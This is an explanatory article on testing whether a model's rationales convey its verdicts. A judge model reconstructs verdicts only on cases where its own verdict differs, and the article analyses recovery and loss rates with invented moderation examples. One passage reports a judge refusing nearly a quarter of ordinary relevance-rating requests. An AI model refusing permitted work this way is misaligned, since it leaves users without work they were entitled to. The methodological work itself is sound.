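# Testing a rationale only on cases where the judge model's own verdict differs

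## Why a judge can name a verdict without using the rationale

A language model that sorts cases for people, such as posts under a content policy or applications for a loan, can give reasons along with each decision. One way to test those reasons is to show them to a second language model, withhold the decision, and ask what the first model decided. A correct answer is weaker evidence than it seems that the reasons conveyed the decision. The second model can usually decide the case for itself, so it may have answered correctly without using the reasons.

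In an invented example, a platform bans a list of slurs, except in journalism and education. A user posts that a man on the bus called her one of these words, and she spells the word out. The *producing model* reads the policy and the post and chooses a *verdict* from a fixed list of options, here "violates the policy" or "does not". It chooses "violates". It also writes a *rationale*, which gives its reasons for the verdict. The rationale says that the word is on the list and that a personal story is neither journalism nor education. A second model, the *judge*, receives the policy, the post and the rationale, but not the verdict. The judge must name the producing model's verdict, and its answer is called the *reconstruction*.

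Suppose the reconstruction is "violates", which is right. To tell whether the rationale affected that answer, we would need to know what the judge would have answered from the policy and the post alone, which the test did not record. Some models would take the post down because the word is on the list, and they would have answered "violates" without the rationale. Others would leave it up because the writer is reporting abuse, and for them the rationale probably changed the answer.

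### Simulatability, faithfulness and plausibility

Such tests are based on *simulatability*, the idea that an explanation is good to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two versions of the task from earlier work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, the observer gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the model's output on an altered version of the input. Reconstructing a verdict from its rationale is forward simulation on the case the rationale explains. Hase and Bansal used human observers. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a language model as the observer and applied the test to explanations in ordinary prose.

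Simulatability is easy to confuse with faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing it is to people. They think it is dangerous to conflate the two. In their example, a human judge in court sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

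The post about the bus shows how a rationale can have some of these three properties without the others. Suppose the model that produced the rationale would have flagged the same word in a newspaper report. Then the missing exception played no part in its verdict, and the rationale is unfaithful. The rationale still reads well, and a judge can easily get from it to "violates".

Experiments have found the same gaps. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe asking GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said the opposite. Across many such questions, Chen and colleagues compared how plausible people found an explanation with how often it helped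 an observer correctly predict the model's answers to related questions. The correlation was 0.012. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388, so noise in the ratings cannot explain the result.

People can also predict a model's labels accurately without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated classifier would label irregular curves. Each curve had a highlight over the part that supposedly decided its label. The researchers designed the curves so that general knowledge would not help. Some participants predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Of the 51 who saw fully accurate highlights, only 14 named the right pattern.

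Definitions of faithfulness differ. Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness, because earlier papers had often measured faithfulness by whether a trained program could predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) does the same and allows language models as well as people to be observers. Jacovi and Goldberg's stricter definition concerns what actually determined the verdict, so successfully reconstructing the verdict from the rationale doesn't settle whether the rationale is faithful.

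### What agreement alone can earn

A judge that ignores the rationales and decides each case itself will still name the producing model's verdict whenever its own verdict is the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the two models, working separately, reach the same verdict on 900 of 1,000 posts. This judge scores 90%. A second judge with the same opinions, which uses the rationales to correct half of its 100 mismatches, scores 95%. Both scores make the rationales look good, even though the first judge ignored them.

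In work on simulatability, Hase, Zhang and colleagues argued that an observer's correct prediction is not evidence about an explanation if the observer could have guessed the output from the input alone. Hase and Bansal tried to prevent such guessing in their human study by using equal numbers of items the model had got right and wrong, so that participants could not succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the model had found it too. Even so, participants predicted the model correctly about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on census records before seeing any explanation. This may be partly because they had already studied some examples of the model's behaviour.

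The most detailed recent evidence with language models as observers comes from *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), which reran and extended the protocol of *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). In both studies a language model, the simulator, tries to predict the labels that a separate text classifier, the task model, gives to short texts. The simulator receives a description of the task, then in most conditions some examples, and finally new texts to label. The 2026 study used six datasets, covering film reviews, news topics, emotions and the occupations of people in short biographies. Its simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, all small by current standards.

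Seven prompts differed in what the simulator got to see beforehand:

| Prompt | Material given besides the task description and class names |
|---|---|
| B1 | None |
| B2 | 20 example texts with the task model's predictions |
| C1 | Concepts that matter to the task model for each class |
| C2 | The class concepts and the 20 examples |
| C3 | As C2, plus the concepts behind each example's prediction |
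| A | The 20 examples, each with the words that weighed most in the prediction |
| R | The 20 examples, each with a written rationale for the prediction |

B1 and B2 are baselines without explanations. A simulator given B1 has no information about this particular task model, so any success must come from its own reading of the texts.

Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers balanced their samples, so the task model had labelled half of the texts correctly and half incorrectly. A simulator that always gives the correct label would therefore agree with the task model on only the first half and score 0.5. On several datasets B1 scored above 0.7. At most 0.5 of that can come from the correctly labelled half, so more than 0.2 must come from the other half, which means B1 matched more than 40% of the task model's errors.

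The simulators reproduced a good share of the task model's mistakes with no information about that model, which is stranger than a simulator doing well because it knows the right answers. The mistakes probably overlap because texts that mislead one classifier tend to mislead another. For example, a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's could mislead both. Some of the shared mistakes may also come from wrong labels in the dataset.

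Adding explanations changed little. Predictions made under different prompts, including B1, agreed exactly 77% to 90% of the time. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally added one to three percentage points over the matching baseline, and written rationales gave no reliable gain over examples alone. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with explanations than without. The content of an explanation could also matter surprisingly little. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method included "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" among its concepts for a dentist, while another listed scholarship and professorships as a sign against the label. Both methods had a mean score of 0.712.

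On IMDB film reviews, the simulators were clearly solving the task themselves. With B1, every simulator matched the correct label more than 90% of the time, while agreement with the task model stayed between 45% and 53% across the prompts. Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce another classifier's output, even where they would disagree, did not help, and in a comparison using Qwen-3.5-9B it generally lowered the scores.

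Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the simulator had to separate labels such as anger, annoyance and neutral, or admiration, approval and caring. The task model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was only 0.541 on that dataset. The simulators' scores without explanations were lower there, so explanations had more room to improve them. Poché and colleagues take this pattern as support for their shortcut hypothesis, that a simulator's predictions depend mainly on its own knowledge of the task and less on the explanations.

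They caution that their results might not hold for larger or better models, because their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. The simulators had also very probably met these kinds of task in training. High agreement between prompts does not establish that the simulators leave explanations unused, since a simulator may use an explanation that merely confirms the answer it would have given anyway.

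These experiments also differ from verdict reconstruction in the help the simulator received. The explanations accompanied only the study examples, not the text under test, and a separate small model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrote the rationales. A judge that sees the producing model's own rationale for the case it is judging has much more direct help. The experiments show how well a simulator can do without that help, but not how much the help would improve its performance.

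Work on a related task suggests that whether a judge uses the rationale depends on the model. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade the candidate against the reference. They then replaced the reference with a false one. A model following the instructions should pass a candidate that matches the false reference, but many models did not. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop nearly vanished when the false reference matched the answer the grading model would have given. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when grading, and warned that newer models may do the same. A reference answer is not a rationale,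 but it can create a similar conflict, in which the prompt supports one answer and the model's training supports another.

Rationales can still be useful to an observer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from 18 models by having other models predict each model's answers to slightly altered questions. Access to the explanation raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so the explanations did carry information. A plain accuracy figure would have combined that gain with what the predictors could work out without the explanation.

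### Counting only the disagreements

Balancing the sample by the true label, as both Hase and Bansal and Poché and colleagues did, stops an observer from scoring well just by being right. The observer can still score well by making the same mistakes as the producing model, and the B1 scores suggest that these shared mistakes can be common. Balancing also requires a true label, which content moderation often lacks, since reasonable moderators would disagree over cases like the post about the bus. The judge can name the verdict without using the rationale whenever it agrees with the producing model, whether or not the two are right.

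One common response is to subtract the score that the judge gets without rationales. Another is to set aside the cases where the judge's own answer already matches the verdict. This second method has close relatives in research on simulatability and on how people take advice from AI systems, but it seems to have no standard name and no paper of its own. It has three steps:

1. Record the judge's *independent verdict*. The judge receives the policy and the post, without the rationale or the producing model's verdict, and answers the case itself.
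2. Keep the cases where the independent verdict differs from the producing model's verdict. These form the *disagreement set*. The other cases, the *agreement set*, drop out of the score.
3. Give the judge the rationale for each case in the disagreement set, ask which verdict the producing model gave, and count how often the reconstruction is correct. The post about the bus enters this count only if the judge's independent verdict was "does not", and the judge then scores on it only by answering "violates".

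## Obtaining the judge's independent verdict

The judge gives its independent verdict from only the policy, the case and the list of options. The method credits the rationale whenever the later reconstruction matches the producing model's verdict and the independent verdict did not. Any difference between the two requests besides the rationale can therefore be mistaken for the rationale's effect.

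### Keeping the two requests alike

Suppose the first request contains a summary of the slur policy that omits the exceptions, and the second contains the full text. In the post being judged, a teacher quotes a slur in a history lesson. The judge answers "violates" to the first request and "does not" to the second, which includes the exception for education. If the producing model also allowed the post, the case counts as a success for the rationale, even though the policy text changed the answer.

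The judge also has to choose from the same options as the producing model. If the model could send a post to a human reviewer and the judge could not, every post the model sent there would count as a disagreement. Reversing the question can also create false disagreements. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, describe withdrawing an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template swapped the meanings of yes and no, which inflated disagreement for every judge. A judge asked first whether a post complies and later whether the model found a violation could make the same kind of error. Asking the judge to name the option it chooses avoids this.

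A judge can give different verdicts under two instructions that mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each request unchanged, to separate the effect of wording from the variation a judge shows anyway. On these yes-or-no questions about facts, agreement between two wordings was on average 5.7 percentage points lower than agreement between two identical requests. At that rate, new wording alone would change about 57 verdicts in 1,000, which is a lot if the two models disagree on only 100.

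Other results vary on how often changing the prompt changes the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on ten questions and found that a second prompt template changed the majority verdict over 20 trials in 5 of 20 cases. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) made a larger change, altering the output format and telling the judge to reason before deciding, and reports that Qwen3.5-397B gave the same verdict in 275 of 299 cases. The tasks and judges differed too much for a general estimate.

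The two requests must differ in the question they ask, but they can use the same wording for the policy, the case, the options and any instruction to reason first.

The order of the options should also stay fixed. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges comparing two texts tend to favour the first, especially when the texts are close in quality. Their withdrawn benchmark always put the correct text first, so a judge that always chose the first would have scored perfectly. The new version shows each pair in both orders. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines both orders with three sets of judging criteria, so each judge sees every item six ways. This work concerns pairs of texts, and the effect may be smaller for fixed labels like "violates" and "does not". Asking for the independent verdict in both orders would show whether order affects a given judge's answer.

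### Hiding the verdict and starting a new conversation

A judge that sees the producing model's verdict before giving its own may simply adopt it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave the answer of a fictitious model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and asked for a final choice. When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer and the advice contradicted it, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time. Even when the prompt described the advice as right half the time, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

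If judges behave similarly here, showing them the verdict would shrink the disagreement set to the cases where they were most confident. The rationale must also stay hidden, since it usually reveals the verdict.

Less obvious cues can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries with no source labels, correct labels, swapped labels, and official-looking badges that carried no information. They report that the judges' verdicts shifted substantially towards the labels and badges. A post copied from a moderation system might carry a "removed" tag or come from a queue for confirmed violations, so the researchers should remove such details.

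The reconstruction needs a new conversation, because a judge that can see its earlier answer tends to stick with it. When Kumaran and colleagues left Gemma's first answer visible, the model followed contradictory advice 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. It never changed its answer when the advice agreed with that answer or when there was no advice.

Gemma was not just copying the displayed answer. In a separate experiment, it had to pick the even number out of two. It changed the displayed answer 8.8% of the time when that answer was its own, and 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one. The effect of showing the answer also disappeared when the prompt attributed it to a different model, with Gemma changing the answer about a third of the time whether or not it was visible.

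In the disagreement set, the judge's earlier verdict always differs from the one it must reconstruct. A judge that repeats its earlier verdict will fail however clear the rationale is, so running both steps in one conversation probably makes rationales look worse than they are. The effect may be weaker than in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, where Gemma was giving its own final answer, because the judge can name another model's verdict without abandoning its own. Still, running the second step in a new conversation removes the problem and takes little extra work.

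The second request also shouldn't reveal that the case comes from the disagreement set. If it did, and there were only two options, a judge that could work out its own verdict could answer correctly just by naming the other option.

If the judge gives its independent verdict in one conversation and is shown the rationale in another, the order doesn't affect its answers, because nothing carries over between the two as it would for a person in a study of advice. Recording the independent verdict first is still good practice, because it stops researchers from rerunning the judge until the disagreement set looks favourable.

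Each case should have its own conversation too. The original ConSim format put 20 texts in one request, and Poché and colleagues changed this to one text per request. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both through direct requests and through an agent program that handled items in batches of fifty. On a five-point rating task, the model's agreement with itself on identical prompts was 99.8% with direct requests and 68.4% with the agent program. The agent program also hid the setting that controls randomness, so batching may not be the only cause of the drop.

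### Refusals, ties and "unsure"

Some answers will not match any of the options. Poché and colleagues excluded answers they could not read, and reported a score for a group of 20 texts only if at least 14 answers were usable. Fewer than 1% were unusable, so the rule had little effect.

On one of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tasks, where judges chose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of requests and gave malformed answers to another 22.4%. Nearly all the other judges refused no requests. Judging posts under a slur policy seems likely to provoke refusals too, perhaps mostly on the worst posts. A score that excluded those posts without reporting it would then cover a milder set of cases than the platform has.

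Counting "unsure" answers as disagreements would be worse, because the judge has no opposing verdict for the rationale to overturn, and even a weak hint may determine its answer. Forcing an undecided judge to choose also has a drawback, because the judge may choose differently the next time.

A workable rule is to let the judge answer "unsure" only if the producing model had that option, and otherwise to require a choice. Refusals, unreadable answers and verdicts that change with the order of the options go into a third group, separate from the disagreement and agreement sets. The researchers report the size of this group and exclude it when calculating the disagreement rate. A refusal at the reconstruction stage should count as a failure, because excluding it would raise the score of a judge that refuses whenever the rationale is hard to follow.

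### The judge's own verdict and its forecast

The independent verdict is the judge's answer to "What is the right verdict?" A *blind forecast* is its answer to "What verdict did that model give?" when it hasn't seen the rationale. The judge can answer the two questions differently without contradicting itself.

Suppose a novelist posts a page of dialogue in which a character uses a banned slur. The policy exempts only journalism and education, so the judge's independent verdict is "violates". The prompt also tells the judge that the producing model is lenient, especially with creative work. If asked to predict the producing model's verdict without seeing the rationale, the judge would say "does not", which is correct. The producing model's rationale is that the insult isn't aimed at a real person. After reading it, the judge correctly answers "does not".

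The case is in the disagreement set and counts as a success for the rationale. But the judge would have given the same answer with a blank rationale, because it already had the information that the producing model was lenient.

A judge can have such expectations even when the prompt tells it nothing about the producing model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, on traits such as giving in to pushback. When the models saw the exact test items, their predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with their actual behaviour. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models seem to have relied mostly on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. If that also holds for policy verdicts, a blind forecast will tend to be right when the producing model behaves like a typical assistant.

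Most recent simulatability studies use the judge's forecast without an explanation as their baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how a smaller model would answer a question about a passage, first without an explanation from that model and then with one. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted that the smaller model would answer 1890. The smaller model wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

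This design does not record how GPT-5-mini would have answered the question itself. It might have correctly answered that the passage contained no answer, but predicted that the smaller model would miss this. Its own answer would then have matched the smaller model's, so the case would have belonged in the agreement set even though the forecast was wrong. In the novelist's case, the forecast was right, but the independent verdict did not match the smaller model's answer.

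### Requiring the forecast to be wrong too

A stricter filter keeps a case only if both the independent verdict and the blind forecast differ from the producing model's verdict. The forecast requires a third request, in another new conversation, that repeats the reconstruction request without the rationale. Any other information about the producing model in the reconstruction request, such as its leniency or examples of its past verdicts, must also be in the forecast request.

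When there are only two options, the two answers must then be the same. The filter keeps only the cases where the judge wrongly predicted that the producing model would agree with it, which excludes the novelist's post.

The stricter filter can change the score substantially. In an invented disagreement set of 100 cases, the judge reconstructs 65 verdicts correctly, a score of 65%. Its blind forecast was already right on 30 of the cases, and it got 28 of those right again with the rationale. The stricter filter removes all 30, leaving 37 correct reconstructions out of 70, or 53%.

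The filter removes 30 cases and requires extra requests. Some of the 28 successes it discards may have come from rationales that would have conveyed the verdict to a judge with no prior knowledge. The filter also tilts the sample towards verdicts that are unusual for the producing model. If the judge correctly predicts many of a lenient model's lenient verdicts, the filter will remove those cases, and the model will have been unexpectedly strict in a larger share of those that remain.

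Mayne and colleagues use a closely related calculation, dividing the gain in accuracy from explanations by the share of blind forecasts that were wrong. The result ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across their 18 models. Unlike the stricter filter, this calculation subtracts forecasts that were correct until the explanation was added, and it does not use the predictor's own verdict. They warn that the result becomes more variable when few blind forecasts are wrong. The same applies to a filter that leaves few cases.

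Requiring a wrong forecast does not remove the need for an independent verdict. The forecast answers the same question as the reconstruction, but it can be poor for reasons unrelated to what the judge knows. When Poché and colleagues told Qwen-3.5-9B to reproduce another classifier's output, its scores generally fell, although the texts and explanations stayed the same.

The researchers did not establish why. One possible reason is that a simulator imitating an unfamiliar classifier predicts mistakes the classifier doesn't make, and so changes answers that would have matched.

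If so, a judge may forecast wrongly even when its own verdict matches the producing model's. After reading the rationale, it may go back to its own verdict and be right only because the two verdicts match. The independent verdict screens out these cases, and the forecast screens out cases like the novelist's, so the stricter filter needs both.

### Several options and graded scales

With more than two options, the judge can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose a platform can remove a post, put a warning on it or leave it up. The judge would remove the post, but the producing model left it up. After reading the rationale, the judge guesses that the producing model chose a warning. The rationale may have moved the judge toward the producing model's decision, but the reconstruction is still wrong. Counting only exact matches is simplest, but it misses these partial moves, which can be counted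 separately.

On a graded scale, researchers also have to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. If models rate posts for severity from 1 to 5 and the platform removes those rated 4 or 5, three reasonable rules give different disagreement sets:

| Judge's rating | Producing model's rating | Any difference | Two points or more | Different action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
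| 4 | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If any difference in score counts as a disagreement, many of the disagreements will be trivial. When judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points more than repeating it did, about three times the loss on yes-or-no questions. Most scores that changed moved by a single point. When the researchers grouped 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points, though they note that a different cut-off would have given a different reduction.

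If the rating decides what happens to the post, the "different action" rule is the natural choice because it compares the actions the ratings would lead to. However, it treats 3 and 4 as opposite verdicts, and many of the disagreements it keeps may be close calls like this. The two-point rule excludes these close calls but misses some posts on which the models would act differently.

The rule for counting a reconstruction as correct has to fit the rule for counting two verdicts as different. Suppose researchers require the two models' ratings to differ by at least two points and accept any reconstruction within one point of the producing model's rating. If the judge's rating is 2 and the producing model's is 4, a reconstruction of 3 would count as correct, although it is equally close to the judge's rating. Researchers can avoid this by requiring an exact match, or by requiring the reconstruction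 to be closer to the producing model's rating than to the judge's. They should settle both rules before they see any reconstructions, since otherwise they could choose the combination that gives the highest score.

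## What the score on disagreement cases measures

The method's score is the share of the disagreement set on which the reconstruction is correct. What it leaves out becomes clear when the other cases are put back beside it. In an invented example, a producing model has sorted 2,000 posts into "violates" and "does not", and the judge's independent verdict differs on 200 of them. The judge then reads all 2,000 rationales and tries to name the producing model's verdicts, with these results:

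| | Reconstruction correct | Reconstruction wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verdict differs (disagreement set) | 130 recovered | 70 missed | 200 |
| Independent verdict matches (agreement set) | 1,764 kept | 36 lost | 1,800 |
| Total | 1,894 | 106 | 2,000 |

The 36 lost cases are those where the judge agreed with the producing model beforehand but named the wrong verdict after reading the rationale. Suppose a user insults a referee with a crude word that isn't on the platform's list, and both models decide the post doesn't violate the policy. The producing model's rationale spends three sentences on how offensive the word is and only a few words on the list. The judge infers from this that the producing model would remove the post, and answers "violates".

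Three rates describe the table:

- The *disagreement rate*, d, is the share of all cases that fall in the disagreement set. Here it is 200 out of 2,000, or 10%.
- The *recovery rate*, r, is the share of the disagreement set on which the reconstruction is correct. Here it is 130 out of 200, or 65%.
- The *loss rate*, h, is the share of the agreement set on which the reconstruction is wrong. Here it is 36 out of 1,800, or 2%.

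The method's score, r, depends only on the top row of the table, so it would be 65% whether the judge lost none, 36 or all of the other 1,800 cases.

### From the recovery rate to the gain in accuracy

Suppose first that the judge has no rationales and offers its independent verdict as its guess at the producing model's verdict. It is then right on the whole agreement set and wrong on the whole disagreement set:

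accuracy without rationales = 1 − d

With rationales, the judge is right on the disagreement cases it recovers and on the agreement cases it doesn't lose:

accuracy with rationales = d·r + (1 − d)(1 − h)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gain:

gain = d·r − (1 − d)·h

The first term is the share of all cases that the judge recovers, and the second is the share that it loses. The gain can't be larger than d, because d is the share of cases that were wrong to begin with. Dividing by d therefore gives the gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible, or the *normalised gain*:

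gain ÷ d = r − ((1 − d)/d)·h

Mayne and colleagues' calculation has the same form, with blind forecasts in place of independent verdicts.

In the example, accuracy rises from 90% to 94.7%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points out of a possible 10. The normalised gain is therefore 47%, which is lower than the 65% recovery rate because the 36 lost cases cancel 36 of the 130 recoveries.

The recovery rate counts the disagreement cases that the judge gets right with a rationale, but not the agreement cases that the rationale leads it to get wrong. If the judge had gotten 130 agreement cases wrong instead of 36, only about 7% of them, its accuracy would have stayed at 90%, but the recovery rate would still have been 65%.

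Small loss rates matter this much because the agreement set is usually much larger than the disagreement set. In the example there are nine agreement cases for each disagreement, so every percentage point on the loss rate takes nine points off the normalised gain. The effect grows as the two models agree more often. The next table keeps the recovery rate at 65% and the loss rate at 2%, and changes only the disagreement rate:

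| Disagreement rate | Accuracy without rationales | Accuracy with rationales | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 88.1% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 94.7% | 47% |
| 5% | 95% | 96.4% | 27% |
| 2% | 98% | 97.3% | −33% |

In the last row, the judge would do better without the rationales, although it recovers as large a share of the disagreements as before. A platform therefore couldn't use the recovery rate to find out whether rationales would help the judge across all its posts.

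The table can also be read as support for the recovery rate. A normalised gain may fall merely because the producing model has become easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow the rules it gave as explanations. Predictors that had not seen the rules then predicted its behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0% before training, which helped to lower the normalised gain. The paper suggests that the gain may also have fallen because the trained model broke its own rules on new prompts. The definition of the recovery rate doesn't include the disagreement rate, so a change in the number of disagreements doesn't automatically change the recovery rate. It may still do so indirectly if the remaining disagreements are of a different kind.

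Physics teachers have argued over the same arithmetic. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016) describes a standard way to score a course, which is to divide the rise in the class average between a test before the course and a test after it by the largest rise possible. People commonly describe the result as the amount students learned divided by the amount they could have learned. It equals the share of wrong answers that students corrected only if nobody who was right on the first test is wrong on the second. McKagan and colleagues cite a critique by Nathaniel Lasry and others, who found that such losses are fairly common. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) follows Lasry in reporting two figures of the same form as r and h, the share of wrong answers that became right and the share of right answers that became wrong.

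Language models that revise their own answers show how far the two figures can diverge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, asked 11 models a set of questions, then asked again so that the models could correct themselves. They derived the same equation, with the model's first answer in place of the independent verdict and the right answer in place of the producing model's verdict. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers, the highest rate of the 11. It was also the only model whose accuracy fell, from 84.3% to 82.3%, because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones and abandoned 11.6% of the right ones. All 11 models are now old, but the equation applies to any model.

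Hase and colleagues scored individual explanations, and their scores correspond to the cells of the two-by-two table. An explanation scored +1 if the observer was right only with it, −1 if the observer was right only without it, and 0 if it made no difference. The gain is the average of these scores over all cases. The recovery rate would give recovered cases +1 and missed cases 0, and would leave out the −1s.

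### What a judge can score without reading

In most tests with two options, 50% is the score of someone who knows nothing. On the disagreement set, a judge that ignores the rationales can score anything from 0% to 100%, depending on what it does instead. The following table applies three such judges to the 2,000 posts:

| Judge | Recovery rate | Loss rate | Accuracy on all 2,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
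| Repeats its independent verdict | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives the opposite of its independent verdict | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Reads the rationales, as in the example | 65% | 2% | 94.7% |

Most judges probably start from their own verdict, which never matches the producing model's on these cases, so a recovery rate of 30% is not necessarily worse than chance. If the loss rate is 1%, the judge rarely changes its verdict and is usually right when it does.

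A judge that always reverses its own verdict is the more serious problem, because it can score 100% even if the rationales are blank. With two options, every switch in the disagreement set counts as a success, so the recovery rate is the rate at which the judge changes its verdict.

Yang and colleagues produced a model that behaved almost exactly like this. They trained Llama 2 7B to give the right answer when shown a question and a wrong answer, then had it answer yes-or-no questions and revise its answers. It corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers but also changed 98.7% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. It had learned to switch because every first answer in its training examples was wrong. When Yang and colleagues mixed in examples whose first answer was right, the model corrected 57.8% of its wrong answers and changed 16.3% of its right ones, and its accuracy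 rose from 62.4% to 74.0%.

The first of these models would have scored nearly perfectly if tested only on initially wrong answers. Something similar could happen to a judge if the researchers trained it on disagreement cases or took all the worked examples in its prompt from them. Telling the judge that the producing model disagreed with it would have the same effect more directly.

A hint that an answer is wrong may be enough to make a model change it. Yang and colleagues tried two prompts for getting Llama 3 8B to revise its answers to the yes-or-no questions. When they simply repeated the question, the model corrected 29.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14.0% of its right ones. When they encouraged it to look for errors, it corrected 62.3% and abandoned 45.4%. The correction rate doubled, but with an initial accuracy of 62.3%, the equation above gives a final accuracy of about 65%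 with the first prompt and 57% with the second.

If researchers try several wordings of the reconstruction request and keep the one with the highest recovery rate, they may choose the wording that makes the judge switch most readily, whatever the rationale contains. Choosing by accuracy over all the cases, or by the recovery and loss rates together, would avoid this.

Judges may also expect a difference without being told of one. Mayne and colleagues showed predictors a model's answer to a question and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly altered version. Without an explanation, predictors wrongly expected a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, depending on the predictor, perhaps because they assumed that the alteration must have mattered. A judge asked what another model decided might likewise suspect that the obvious verdict is wrong, since there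 would otherwise be little reason to ask. Explanations reduced the predictors' false predictions of change to between 12% and 20%, so an explanation can also stop a predictor from switching needlessly.

### Mixing in agreement cases

The safeguard is to give the judge agreement cases too, in requests of exactly the same form, and to report the loss rate beside the recovery rate. If the judge switches at the same rate whatever the rationales contain, the two rates will be equal apart from chance. A recovery rate of 65% with a loss rate of 2% shows that the judge switches much more often when the producing model decided differently, but the same recovery rate would mean little with a loss rate of 60%. Part of the difference between the rates could still arise because the judge is less consistent on disagreement cases and would have changed some verdicts if merely asked again, which needs a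 separate correction.

A judge that sees each case in a new conversation cannot notice that every case so far has been a disagreement, so researchers do not need to mix in agreement cases to hide the pattern. They still need agreement cases because a high recovery rate on disagreement cases could come from the judge either reading the rationale or inverting its own verdict.

Running the judge on all 1,800 agreement cases may cost too much, but a random sample is enough. If the judge loses 4 cases in a sample of 200, the loss rate is again 2%. In the mixed batch of 400, the judge with rationales gets 130 disagreement cases and 196 agreement cases right, which is 81.5%, against 50% without rationales. The gain is as large as 31.5 points only because the researchers made half of the batch disagreements. To find the accuracy on the platform's posts, they have to put the two rates back into the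 formula with the original disagreement rate of 10%, which gives 94.7% as before.

The normalised gain is imprecise because the sample is so small. If the judge had lost 2 of the 200 cases, the normalised gain would be 56%, and if it had lost 6, it would be 38%. The recovery rate wouldn't change, because it doesn't use the sample.

Poché and colleagues similarly recommend including more of the task model's errors in their tests than would occur naturally, so that behaviour specific to that model counts more towards the score. But a simulator that makes the same errors can still score well.

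### Three or more options

Inverting works less well when there are more options, because a judge that rules out its own verdict still has to pick from the others. If the others are equally likely, it will be right half the time with three options and a third of the time with four. A judge that picks at random from the full list will score a third with three options and a quarter with four. A judge that repeats its own verdict still scores 0%.

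The model that Yang and colleagues trained only on wrong answers shows the difference. On MMLU, which has four options per question, a similarly trained model changed 94.9% of its right answers but corrected only 47.6% of its wrong ones. Picking blindly among the other three options would have corrected a third, so the model presumably had some relevant knowledge. But 47.6% is still far below the 98.9% reached when there was only one other answer to choose.

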